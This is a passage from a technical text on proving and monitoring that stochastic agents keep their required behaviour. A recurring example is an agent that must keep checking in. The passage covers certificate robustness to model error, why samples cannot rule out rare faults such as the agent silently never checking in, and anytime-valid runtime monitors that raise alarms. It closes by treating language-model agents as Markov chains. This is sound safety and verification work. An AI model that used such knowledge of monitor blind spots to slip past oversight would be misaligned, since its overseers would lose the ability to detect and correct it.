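The distribution over a state's possible next states may differ between the model and reality. The *total variation distance* δ between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of next states. Moving a total probability of δ between states turns one distribution into the other, and this changes the expected value of V by at most δR, where R is the difference between the largest and smallest values of V. If V falls by ε on average in the model, it therefore falls by at least ε − δR on average in reality, and it remains a certificate as long as δR is below ε.

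For the toy agent, V is 5 at W and 0 at C, so R = 5 and ε = 1. The certificate remains valid for any error below 0.2. No better bound is possible, because an error of 0.2 could mean that the agent never checks in. Data from 10,000 working steps is more than enough, since it gives the chance of a check-in to within about 0.008 with 95% confidence.

R only has to cover the states reachable from s in one step. The losing gambler's certificate V(x) = x has no upper bound, but the next fortune is always x − 1 or x + 1, so R = 2. With a slack of 0.02, the certificate remains valid for errors below 0.01. An error of exactly 0.01 could make the bets fair, and ruin would then take infinitely long on average. 10,000 bets are barely enough, because they determine the chance of winning only to within about 0.01.

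If V meets a condition with equality, even a small error in the transition probabilities can break it. The biased walk that steps up with probability 0.6 had the certificate V₀(x) = (2/3)ˣ, which stays constant on average. If the true probability is 0.59, V₀ rises on average and is no longer a valid certificate. We can tolerate some error by accepting a weaker bound. The function 0.7ˣ works for every probability down to about 0.588, but it bounds the risk of reaching 0 from 10 by 2.8% instead of 1.7%.

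Sometimes even a tiny error in the transition probabilities can change whether the property holds. In the casino from earlier sections, bets are fair while the gambler is solvent, and the gambler almost surely ends up in debt for good. If a solvent gambler instead wins each bet with probability 0.501, there is a positive probability of growing rich forever, so the property no longer holds almost surely. On a finite chain, a small error may invalidate a particular V, but by the graph test the property still holds as long as the error neither adds nor removes a transition.

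Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove a similar bound for finite systems and a fixed policy. Their ranking supermartingale V is the expected number of steps to a target, so in the model it falls by exactly 1 per step in expectation. The error η is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's kernel and the real system's over all states and actions. The certificate carries over to the real system if η times the largest value of V is below 1. This condition is at least twice as strict as the bound above, because moving a probability of δ from one successor state to another changes two entries of the kernel by δ each.

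They tested the condition on seven small systems by computing V on a model and then perturbing the model to get the "real" system. The table shows four of these systems.

| System | Error η | Largest V | Guaranteed fall | Actual smallest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Cycle with one rare transition | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cycle with only rare forward moves | 0.017 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
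| 100 states, one rare transition | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.7 | 0.96 |

V remained a certificate in all seven systems, including the three where the theorem did not guarantee this. Akshay and colleagues conclude that their condition is conservative. But each test used only one perturbation, and a different one of the same size could have had a much worse effect. In the second row, the rare transition has probability 0.01. An error of 0.02 is exactly enough to remove that transition by moving its probability elsewhere, and the target may then be unreachable. The bound is conservative partly because it has to cover such cases.

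### A leak in the toy agent

Now suppose the toy agent has a rare fault. At each working step, it moves with some small probability λ to a new state L, where it works forever and never checks in. L belongs to A because the agent is still working, but it does not belong to B.

If λ is positive, the chance of avoiding L for n working steps is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. The agent therefore reaches L with probability one, and from then on it works forever without checking in. The property *if it works forever, it checks in forever* has probability one if λ = 0 and probability zero for every positive λ. If λ is one in a million, the agent works for a million steps on average and checks in about 200,000 times before reaching L.

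The bound δR doesn't help, because it requires V to be finite at every state the process can reach. At L, V would have to fall by ε on average, but the next state is L again, so no finite value of V satisfies this.

The guarantee holds again if the agent can leave L. Suppose a watchdog program restarts a stuck agent in W with probability 0.001 at each step. If λ is 0.0001, then V(C) = 0, V(W) = 5.5 and V(L) = 1005.5 is a certificate with ε = 1. For other values of λ, V(W) = 5 + 5000λ and V(L) = V(W) + 1000. The property now holds for every λ up to 0.8, so the proof doesn't require knowing how rare the fault is. It does require the watchdog's chance of restarting the agent to stay above zero forever.

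### Why data cannot exclude the leak

Suppose the agent has completed 10,000 working steps without the fault. The usual 95% upper bound on λ is the value at which such a clean record would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − λ)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 0.0003.

So the fault may still occur in up to about 3 of every 10,000 steps. At that rate, the agent would have about a 5% chance of completing another 10,000 steps without the fault. A million clean steps would lower the bound to about 3 in a million, but no finite number of clean steps would lower it to zero. The data are therefore compatible with the property holding with either probability one or probability zero.

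The record supports 95% confidence that the agent has at least a 74% chance of getting through the next 1,000 working steps without the fault.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every step has the same λ and that an observer can tell L from W at once. In a larger model each state could have its own leak, so each needs its own record. If 10,000 steps from each of 1,000 states show no leak, then with 95% confidence the leak probability is at most about 1 in 1,000 in every state.

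A Bayesian analysis moves the difficulty into the prior. If all values of λ between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, the probability that λ is exactly zero is zero, and it stays zero whatever the data show. If we instead give λ = 0 a prior probability of one half and spread the rest evenly, the same 10,000 clean steps raise it to 99.99%. The choice between the two priors has to come from knowledge of how the agent works. (Monitoring the agent after deployment, as Giacobbe and colleagues propose, can reveal errors that earlier data missed.)

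### Which properties can be learned from samples

The same difficulty affects learning a policy. A learning problem is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnable if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal answer with high probability from a number of samples fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues require this number to be polynomial in the size of the environment and the desired accuracy and confidence. They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. "p holds for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "p eventually holds" and "p always holds" do not.

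Their proof uses two environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. In both, the agent waits at a state g and can choose between two actions. One action leads to a good state h with probability p, the other leads to a bad state q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays at g. The two environments differ only in which action is the good one. An algorithm that has never seen the agent leave g can only guess, and it guesses wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ in both, it needs at least

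log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number chosen in advance is enough.

To extend the argument to other formulas, Yang and colleagues label the states so that only reaching h satisfies the formula. For "the agent checks in infinitely often", the agent could check in at every step in g and h but never in q. However long it has been checking in at g, it may still go on to satisfy or violate the formula.

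In experiments on such environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples that existing reinforcement learning algorithms needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell how long to train.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved a weaker version of the theorem in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They also showed that using rewards doesn't avoid the problem if the rewards must be fixed before the transition probabilities are known. For any discounted reward meant to encode reaching a goal, there are transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest expected reward is not the one most likely to reach the goal. A policy that reaches the goal quickly but sometimes fails can have a higher expected reward than one that always succeeds after a very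 long wait. Undiscounted average rewards work for reaching a goal and for safety, but Alur and colleagues prove that no single finite average-reward scheme works for "infinitely often" in every environment.

These theorems concern finding a good policy, but Akshay and colleagues show that checking a given policy has the same problem. In their example, a state leads to the target with a tiny probability and otherwise loops back to itself. Until the transition to the target appears in the data, the target seems unreachable from that state. If the transition has probability 0.001, any algorithm needs about 3,000 samples to produce a correct certificate with 95% probability, and this number grows without limit as the transition probability shrinks. They conclude that the system's size and the desired confidence alone cannot determine how many samples are enough to learn a certificate or check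 a proposed one.

### What a known minimum probability adds

We can recover the guarantees if we know a number p_min > 0 such that every possible transition has at least this probability. If p_min is 0.001, the probability that a leak in the toy agent stays hidden for 10,000 working steps is below one in 20,000. A clean record of that length is therefore strong evidence that there is no leak, and so that the property holds with probability one.

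Akshay and colleagues use p_min to learn a certificate. They estimate the kernel from samples, compute the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model, and use their error bound to extend the certificate from the estimated model to the real system. They conclude that the learned function is a valid certificate with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples. If it is, the policy reaches the target with probability one from every state.

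Let D be the largest number of steps in a shortest path to the target. For p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, the proof requires the total error η to be below about 3 in 100 million. The paper leaves open whether the number of samples must grow exponentially with D.

If we have a complete list of the states and can sample from each one directly, we can build a certificate without estimating the transition probabilities. We need only an observed path from each state to the target and a lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities. Let d be the number of steps in the shortest observed path from a state to the target, and let D be the largest such d. Every target state has the value 0, and the value rises by (1/p_min)^(D − d + 1) between distance d − 1 and distance d. For p_min = 0.1 and D = 3, the values at distances 1, 2 and 3 are 1,000, 1,100 and 1,110.

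At distance 1, the process reaches the target with probability at least 0.1, which lowers the value by 1,000. In the worst case, it moves to distance 3 the rest of the time, which raises the value by 110. So the value falls on average by at least 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 110 = 1. The same calculation gives an average fall of at least 1 at the other distances, whatever the remaining probabilities are.

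This certificate holds without a confidence level, because every observed transition is real. Unlucky sampling can only delay the certificate, by leaving some state without an observed path to the target. With 1,000 states and p_min = 0.1, about 100 samples from each state give at least a 95% chance of finding a path from every state. But the certificate's bound on the time to the target is very loose, because its values grow exponentially with D.

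Other knowledge about the environment can restore guarantees. Yang and colleagues mention knowing a time by which the system settles into its long-run behaviour. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the *ε-recurrence time*, which measures how quickly a policy approaches satisfaction of the property. This time grows as the rare transitions become rarer, so knowing an upper bound on it helps in much the same way as knowing p_min.

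Such knowledge has to come from a source other than the samples. The designer of a dice game or a simulator may know p_min. For a robot with continuous noise, p_min is meaningless because each next state has probability zero. For an agent that deals with people, there may be no plausible transition kernel to which the assumption could apply.

### One unknown parameter that stays fixed

Sometimes the kernel is known except for a few numbers, such as a failure rate or the strength of the wind. Mallik and Žikelić (2026) handle this case in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* with a construction they call *parameter flattening*. They add the unknown parameter u to the state, let it start at any value in a given region, and hold it constant. The result is an ordinary system with no unknown parameters, so existing certificates apply. A certificate V(s, u) proves that the property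 holds with at least the stated probability for every starting state and every value of u in the region, without assigning probabilities to the values of u.

For example, if the toy agent's chance u of a check-in at each working step lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then V(W, u) = 10 and V(C, u) = 0 form a certificate for the whole range.

If u can be any positive number up to 1, the property still holds for each value, but no single ordinary Streett supermartingale proves it for all of them. V would have to be at least ε/u higher at W than at C, and ε/u exceeds any fixed limit M as u approaches zero. The generalised version proves it with V(W, u) = 1/u. If a leak's rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.0003, neither kind of certificate exists, because the property is false for every rate except zero.

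When the policy also has to be chosen, the definition lets it depend on u. This suits an operator who can measure the wind before choosing a controller. If nobody will know u, the search must be restricted to policies that don't depend on it. This distinction doesn't matter when the policy is already fixed.

The running example of Mallik and Žikelić is a walk on the interval from −2 to 150. While the position s is between 0 and 100, the next position is

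s + a + u₁ + u₂ · (random number between −0.75 and 0.25),

where the controller chooses a between 0 and 0.6. Outside that interval the walk stops. It starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. For u₁ between 0.25 and 0.5 and u₂ = 1, their tool returned the policy a = 0.6 and the certificate 0.5u₁ − 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ · s.

This region is easy because every step moves the walk up by at least 0.1, whatever the noise. The certificate is valid, but its value falls by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step. It therefore bounds the average time to the target at more than five trillion steps, although the true average is at most about 150. Such a certificate also has almost no tolerance for errors that the parameters don't cover. A solver that only has to satisfy the inequalities does not maximize the slack, so a user who wants more needs to set a minimum as a constraint.

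A second example in the paper appears to contain an error. It states that for u₁ between −0.25 and −0.125 and u₂ = 1, every policy keeps the walk at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1. But with a = 0.6, the walk still moves up by at least 0.1 per step on average, so it almost always passes 90, and the printed certificate rises instead of falling. The constants may be misprinted.

The experiments used the same walk and divided the parameter range into boxes. For each box, the tool tried to prove either that some policy reaches the target with probability at least 0.9, or that every policy avoids it with probability at least 0.1. If it could prove neither, it split the box in half and tried again. In all three versions of the task, the faster of two solvers decided at least 85% of the range in under two and a half minutes. The construction also covers Streett supermartingales, but the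 experiments tested only reachability and safety, with a single state variable.

### Probabilities that can change at every step

Assuming a fixed parameter may be too optimistic. Suppose an agent has two working states, W₁ and W₂, and starts at W₁ after each check-in. During day shifts, W₁ leads to W₂ and W₂ leads to a check-in. During night shifts, W₁ leads to a check-in and W₂ leads to W₁. If it is always day or always night, the agent checks in regularly. But if the shift changes at every step, so that it is day whenever the agent is at W₁ and night whenever it is at W₂, the agent alternates between the two states and never checks in. A certificate V(s, u) can't rule this out, because its values may differ between day and night.

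A *robust Markov decision process* models transition probabilities that can change over time. It gives each state and action a set of allowed distributions for the next state, and an imagined opponent chooses one at every step, possibly using the whole history. A guarantee must hold for every sequence of choices the opponent could make. For a fixed policy on an infinite state space, one way to prove such a guarantee is to find a single V that satisfies the certificate's inequality for every allowed distribution. The proof from the second section then applies unchanged, because it doesn't assume that the kernel stays the same.

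For finite systems, *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that decide whether some policy satisfies a parity condition with probability one against every opponent. Its experiments use systems with up to thousands of states. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact probability that the best policy can guarantee when linear inequalities describe the sets of distributions.

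With a fixed policy, this computation takes polynomial time. The algorithm first looks for groups of states in which the opponent can trap the run and visit every state infinitely often. In the paper, the largest priority that recurs decides the condition, so the whole group is bad if its largest priority is odd. If that priority is even, the algorithm removes the states that have it and searches the rest of the group again. The guaranteed probability is then the probability of never reaching a bad group when the opponent tries to reach one.

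A linear program finds this probability. Its unknowns are the expected number of times the run visits each state and the expected number of times it takes each transition. The allowed distributions limit the ratios between these numbers, and multiplying by the number of visits turns these limits into linear inequalities.

When the policy is also unknown, the algorithm repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. With a limit of two minutes per task, it handled up to about 1,200 states on a warehouse problem where the stock must be above a threshold infinitely often. An older method, which replaces each set of distributions with its corner points, ran out of time at a few hundred states. On a grid world where each action has at most three outcomes, the older method was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states.

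The choice of sets matters as much as the algorithm. Often, each set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the estimate. If the model includes the state L, such a set lets the opponent send the toy agent there with a small probability at every working step, so the guaranteed probability of satisfying the property is zero. To prove that the property holds almost surely, the user has to declare that transition impossible, and data alone can't justify this, as shown above.

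### Certificates built from samples

Several recent methods build a certificate directly from samples, without estimating the transition kernel. With a stated *confidence* over the random samples, the certificate guarantees that the system satisfies the property with at least a stated *probability*. If the confidence is 99% and the probability is 95%, at most 1% of sample sets would produce a false claim. Even when the claim is true, the system may still fail on up to 5% of its runs.

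The methods differ in what the probability covers. In *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025), a new trajectory drawn in the same way as the samples satisfies the certificate's conditions with probability at least 1 − ε. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) needs no formula for the dynamics. It shows that, with high confidence over the samples, all but a fraction α₁ of states have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of being safe one step later. For a certificate with 20 coefficients, 99% confidence, and α₁ and α₂ both set to 1%, the theorem requires about 512,000 samples. Multiplying the one-step probabilities doesn't give a bound for many steps, because the system may move into one of the excluded states.

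Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, obtain a safety guarantee for all future time. They assume that the formula for the next state is known and continuous, and that the noise is independent at each step and has a known, bounded range. Only the noise distribution is unknown. The earlier *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) covers a finite number of steps, also with known dynamics.

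Their method rests on a theorem about closed and bounded safe sets. Some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever exactly when the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, which the system can't leave under any noise in the range. Finding such a set requires the dynamics and the range of the noise, but no samples. The samples are needed only to show that the system gets there:

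1. Compute a robust invariant set S inside the safe set.
2. Draw M noise samples. Find a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and, under every sampled noise value, grows by at least a factor γ > 1 at each safe state outside S.
3. Certify the states where h is at least some β > 0. If h is at most H outside S, a run on which h keeps growing must enter S within K steps, where K is about log(H/β)/log γ.

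If h has m coefficients and the number of samples M is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m), then with confidence 1 − δ, each step from a certified state outside S makes h grow as required with probability at least 1 − ε. Therefore, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the samples, *every certified starting state* stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. With 20 coefficients, 99% confidence and ε = 0.001, the method needs about 49,000 samples. If H/β = 100 and γ = 1.1, then K = 49 and the guaranteed probability is about 95%.

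Inside S, the system stays safe with probability one, and this guarantee has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on the samples. For the controller x′ = 0.5x + w, the earlier proof that x can't leave its band used only the range of the noise, from −0.1 to 0.1. Above the band, V(x) = x falls by at least 0.4 per step for any noise in that range, so the original property holds for every noise distribution on that interval. But if the limit of 0.1 is only the largest value among 10,000 measurements, a larger disturbance may occur in about 3 of every 10,000 steps, and the proof no longer covers the real system.

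## Testing the certificate while the agent runs

Every proof so far assumes a transition kernel that the deployed system may not follow. No finite run can refute the claim that an agent checks in infinitely often, but a certificate replaces that claim with a condition on each step, and observations can provide evidence against that condition. Giacobbe and colleagues use this in a monitor that follows a single run and raises an alarm when the certificate's expected change appears to exceed what the proof allows.

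*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) covers systems without randomness, where a single step on which the certificate fails to fall is a violation. In a stochastic system, a valid certificate may rise on many individual steps, so a monitor has to collect evidence about the certificate's expected change, which it can't observe directly.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every step doesn't work, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, survey tests that remain valid no matter how often the data are checked. In these tests, a gambler bets against a hypothesis at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true, and large winnings are evidence that it is false. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025)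 uses the same idea to monitor whether a deployed model's expected loss exceeds a limit.

### One bet per step

The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and does the following at each step:

1. Record the change in the certificate V from the current state to the next.
2. Subtract the allowed drift. For a Streett supermartingale, this is −ε in A outside B, M in B, and 0 elsewhere.
3. Divide the result by a bound b that is large enough to keep this *score* from ever falling below −1.
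4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + stake × score, where the stake is a number between 0 and 1.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

The monitor must fix b and the stake before it observes the next state. If the certificate's condition holds, the result of step 2 is then at most zero on average, and so is the score. The expected next wealth is therefore at most the current wealth. The wealth can't become negative, because the score is at least −1 and the stake is at most 1. The wealth is therefore a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ and causes a false alarm is at most δ.

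The condition may also hold for a while and then fail. For this case, Giacobbe and colleagues consider a copy of the wealth that stops changing just before the first violation. This copy is a supermartingale whatever happens later, so the probability of an alarm before the first violation is also at most δ.

The test doesn't require known transition probabilities or independent observations. The stake can follow any rule that uses only past observations. A poor rule delays alarms but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

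The true false-alarm probability can be below δ. For the toy agent, with V(W) = 5 and V(C) = 0, a working step without a check-in scores 1/4 and a check-in scores −1 if b = 4. With a stake of 1, the first check-in reduces the wealth to zero. For δ = 0.05, a false alarm therefore occurs only if the first 14 steps are all working steps without a check-in, which has probability 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold when the gap between δ and the true probability can be computed. Computing it requires knowing more about the wealth's distribution than a certificate's inequality provides.

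### A robot on a hill

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the monitor with a robot that starts at position 10 and has to reach the region from 0 to 1. At each step, the robot moves 0.01 forward with probability 0.75 or slips 0.01 back with probability 0.25. The certificate V(x) = x therefore decreases by 0.005 per step on average, which is the decrease the monitor tests for.

Subtracting the allowed drift of −0.005 gives 0.015 for a slip and −0.005 for a forward step. Dividing by b = 0.02 gives scores of 3/4 and −1/4, which average to zero at the assumed slip probability.

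Now suppose the true slip probability is 0.75. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The natural logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

0.75 × log 1.375 + 0.25 × log 0.875 ≈ 0.205

per step. For δ = 0.05 the wealth must reach 20, whose logarithm is about 3, so the alarm takes roughly 15 observations.

The choice of b greatly affects how soon the alarm is raised. Setting b = 0.005 would also keep the scores at −1 or above, with values of 3 and −1. The best stake is then 2/3, which triples the wealth at each slip and divides it by three at each forward step, so the alarm takes only five or six observations. These factors are the ratios of the true probabilities to the assumed ones, 0.75/0.25 and 0.25/0.75. Ramdas and colleagues explain that no bet makes wealth grow faster when both distributions are known.

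But such small values of b are valid only if the robot never moves more than a short distance in one step, and this has to be true of the deployed robot as well as the model. If we don't know that it is, the only safe bound on how far V can fall in one step is its current value, because V is non-negative. At position 10, b is then about 10, and b grows as the robot slides back, so the alarm takes about 7,000 observations even with the full stake.

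### Choosing the stake

A constant stake loses wealth while the certificate is valid. In the hill example with b = 0.02, a stake of one half reduces typical wealth to about four millionths after 600 normal steps. If the slip probability then jumped to 0.75, the alarm would take about 75 observations to go off instead of 15.

One remedy is to keep part of the wealth in reserve and use it to open new betting accounts at regular intervals. An account opened at the moment of the change with 5% of the original wealth could trigger the alarm on its own after about 29 observations. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the new accounts are funded entirely from the original wealth.

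The other remedy is to predict the next score from past scores and bet only if the prediction is positive. In the simpler of two rules, S is a weighted sum of past scores and U is the same weighted sum of their squares. The stake is S/(2U), limited to between 0 and one half. If 10 of the robot's last 20 steps were slips and each step has weight 1, then S = 5, U = 6.25 and the stake is 0.4. If only five were slips, as the model predicts on average, S is zero and the monitor doesn't bet. The second rule uses the stake that would have produced the fastest growth on the weighted past scores.

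The weights can favour recent scores or scores from nearby states. Recent scores are more useful if the system changes over time, for example because a motor wears out, while scores from nearby states are more useful if the problem occurs only in certain places. For example, if a robot crosses the same icy patch once an hour, the scores from its last crossing predict the scores on the next crossing better than those from the dry ground just before the patch.

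Nobody knows in advance how recent or how near is best, so the monitor can divide its wealth among several settings. If it divides the wealth equally among five, the best setting's share has to grow five times as much to raise the alarm alone. In the hill example, this takes about eight more observations.

An even simpler monitor works for a barrier certificate, which only has to avoid rising on average. With a stake of 1 and b = V(x), the wealth equals V's current value divided by its starting value, so it is enough to watch V itself (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*). In their test on a learned barrier that was invalid from the start, the alarm rate exceeded the 5% false-alarm level for 79% of starting states with an adaptive stake, and for 24% with the fixed stake of 1.

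### Detection rates and delays

Giacobbe and colleagues tested three weightings on control systems for which they could compute the true expected changes. The table gives the number of runs out of 50 that raised an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay in observations. Each run had at most 32,768 observations.

| System and change | Steps that violate the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
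|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear system, control 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear system, control 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

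In the building, the condition fails at some temperatures but holds on average over the whole run, so with equal weights the predicted score is usually negative and the monitor rarely bets. Only the weighting by nearby states isolates the temperatures where the certificate fails. Across all 18 disturbed control settings, the monitor raised an alarm in 84% of runs with this weighting, compared with 30% for equal weights and 28% for recent scores.

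Giving recent scores more weight worked better on artificial processes where the fault began late or ended quickly. For one late fault, the median delay was 575 observations with a suitable time window and 3,204 when all scores had equal weight.

The third set of tests used 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues. When the monitor tested only whether V rises on average, it raised an alarm in 43% of disturbed runs with weighting by nearby states, and in about 11% with either of the other two weightings. Giacobbe and colleagues had slowed the systems down to get longer runs and did not verify the certificates for the slowed versions, so it is unknown how many runs violated the condition. The alarm rates therefore do not show what share of violations the monitor detected.

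### What silence means

The guarantee limits false alarms but puts no general limit on missed violations. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a detection bound only for violations that are strong and persistent. Suppose that the expected score is at least m at every one of N observations and that no score exceeds 1. If an account with wealth c uses the constant stake m/2, the alarm comes within these observations with probability at least 1 − γ, provided that

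N ≥ (8/m²) × log(1/(δγc)).

For the robot with a slip probability of 0.75, m is 0.5. With c = 1 and δ = γ = 0.05, the bound is 192 observations for this robot and about 480,000 for m = 0.01, which is many times the length of any run in the experiments. The linear system with 5% weaker control had an average expected score of about 0.01, which explains why most of its runs ended without an alarm even though every step violated the condition.

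The monitor also tests only the states that the run visits. If the robot never crosses the hill, the absence of alarms is no evidence about how often it would slip there. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) covers more states by verifying a neural barrier function over a region ahead of the current state while the system runs, but only up to a finite prediction horizon.

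A rare transition may leave no trace until it happens. For example, the leak from the previous section leaves the toy agent working forever. If an observer can't tell this stuck state from W, every step after the leak scores 1/4. With a stake of one half, a wealth of 1 reaches 20 after 26 such steps. This alarm is late but still useful, because someone can restart the agent. If the rare transition takes a robot over a cliff, an alarm can't prevent the fall, because there is no evidence before it.

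A monitor can raise an alarm even when the property holds. If the robot's slip probability is 0.3, V still falls by 0.004 per step on average, so the robot almost surely reaches its target. But a monitor that tests for a fall of 0.005 will tend to raise an alarm if the run is long enough. In one of Cao and colleagues' benchmarks, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none became unsafe. A user who cares only whether the robot arrives, not how fast, can test for a smaller fall.

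### Betting against the model

A monitor can also test the transition probabilities themselves. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) bet on the next state against a model that gives a range for each probability. A transition that the model rules out raises an alarm the first time it occurs. This would reveal the toy agent's leak immediately if an observer could tell the stuck state from W. But such a monitor also reacts to harmless changes. For example, it could raise an alarm if the robot slipped less often than the model predicts, even though the certificate would still be valid.

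Some mismatches are invisible to a particular monitor no matter how long it runs. In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, the model says that an agent on a line of cells moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75, but wind actually raises this to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. A monitor based on *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome. If the agent chooses both directions equally often, outcomes with a predicted probability of 0.75 occur 75% of the time overall, so the monitor cannot detect the mismatch.

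If the agent chooses left 90% of the time, this monitor does detect the wind after about 1,200 steps. A monitor that learns each transition separately takes about 2,100. A third monitor, which uses the cells' coordinates and so can learn that the wind always blows to the right, takes about 350.

### What the monitor needs and what an alarm can trigger

The monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues needs a certificate with its allowed drift, a state it can observe at every step, and a valid bound b. If the property uses an automaton, the observed state includes the automaton's state. The monitor doesn't need the policy or the transition probabilities. It places no bets outside the region where the certificate's condition applies, so a separate check should detect departures from the supporting invariant, because even one departure refutes the proof.

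Giacobbe and colleagues leave the response to an alarm for future work, but Cao and colleagues tested an emergency stop that locks a robot arm's joints when an alarm is raised. A neural policy controlled the arm using camera images and written instructions. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push against the hand. Without the stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With the stop, this fell to 19. In some of those 19, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

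To get earlier alarms, Cao and colleagues had lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the ordinary threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Stopping the arm also can't make it complete its task, which it did in 10 runs with the stop and 12 without it. After they used the recorded runs to correct the policy's commands, the arm completed the task in 101 runs and left the workspace in one.

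These false-alarm limits apply to each run separately. A monitor restarted for each of 1,000 runs at δ = 0.05 can raise up to 50 false alarms on average. Users can limit the chance of even one false alarm by dividing δ among the runs, but this slows detection. They can also divide δ among the conditions of a certificate that has several, such as one for each Streett pair.

An alarm can also trigger a switch to a simpler backup policy or to human control, or start a new round of training and verification. It doesn't identify the cause, which may be a changed environment, a faulty sensor or a certificate that was wrong from the start. A retrained policy needs a new certificate.

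## Language-model agents: state, environment and property

The toy agent has two states, and only one probability in its closed loop matters. A language-model agent reads text, calls tools such as a browser or a command line, and acts on an internet that other people and programs also use. Certifying it requires specifying its state, its transition kernel and the sets A and B.

### A state space too large to list

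A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text in its *context window*, which is the text it can take into account at once. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that this makes the model a finite Markov chain. Its states are all the token sequences that fit in the window. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one.

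A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens allow about 10^500,000 full contexts. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with a much smaller window, Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9632 possible transitions, against 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) notes that only a few words can sensibly follow any given word, so most contexts never occur in real language. But even ten plausible tokens at each position of the 100,000-token window would give 10^100,000 contexts.

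The chain is finite, so the graph test from the first section applies. For a model that generates text on its own forever, the test requires no enumeration of states. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns zero, so the chain can move from any full context to any other by generating that context's tokens in order. Zekri and colleagues prove that such a chain has a single recurrent class, so all full contexts form one bottom component.

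A Streett pair then holds almost surely if B contains at least one full context. If B contains none and A contains at least one, the pair fails. This result doesn't depend on the weights, so it is the same for a trained model and one with random weights.

### Memory, hidden state and changing weights

An agent's next step also depends on things outside the context window, such as a file it wrote last week or what a customer remembers of an earlier conversation.

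| What affects the next step | Can it go into the state? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and files the agent writes | Yes | The state space is infinite if they can grow without limit |
| The date or a step counter | Yes | V needs a value for every point in time |
| Servers and other people's memories | In principle | Nobody can list or observe them all |
| Weights that a fixed rule updates from the agent's experience | Yes | The state includes every setting of the weights |
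| Weights that a developer replaces at will | Only with a model of the developer | Otherwise the kernel changes over time |

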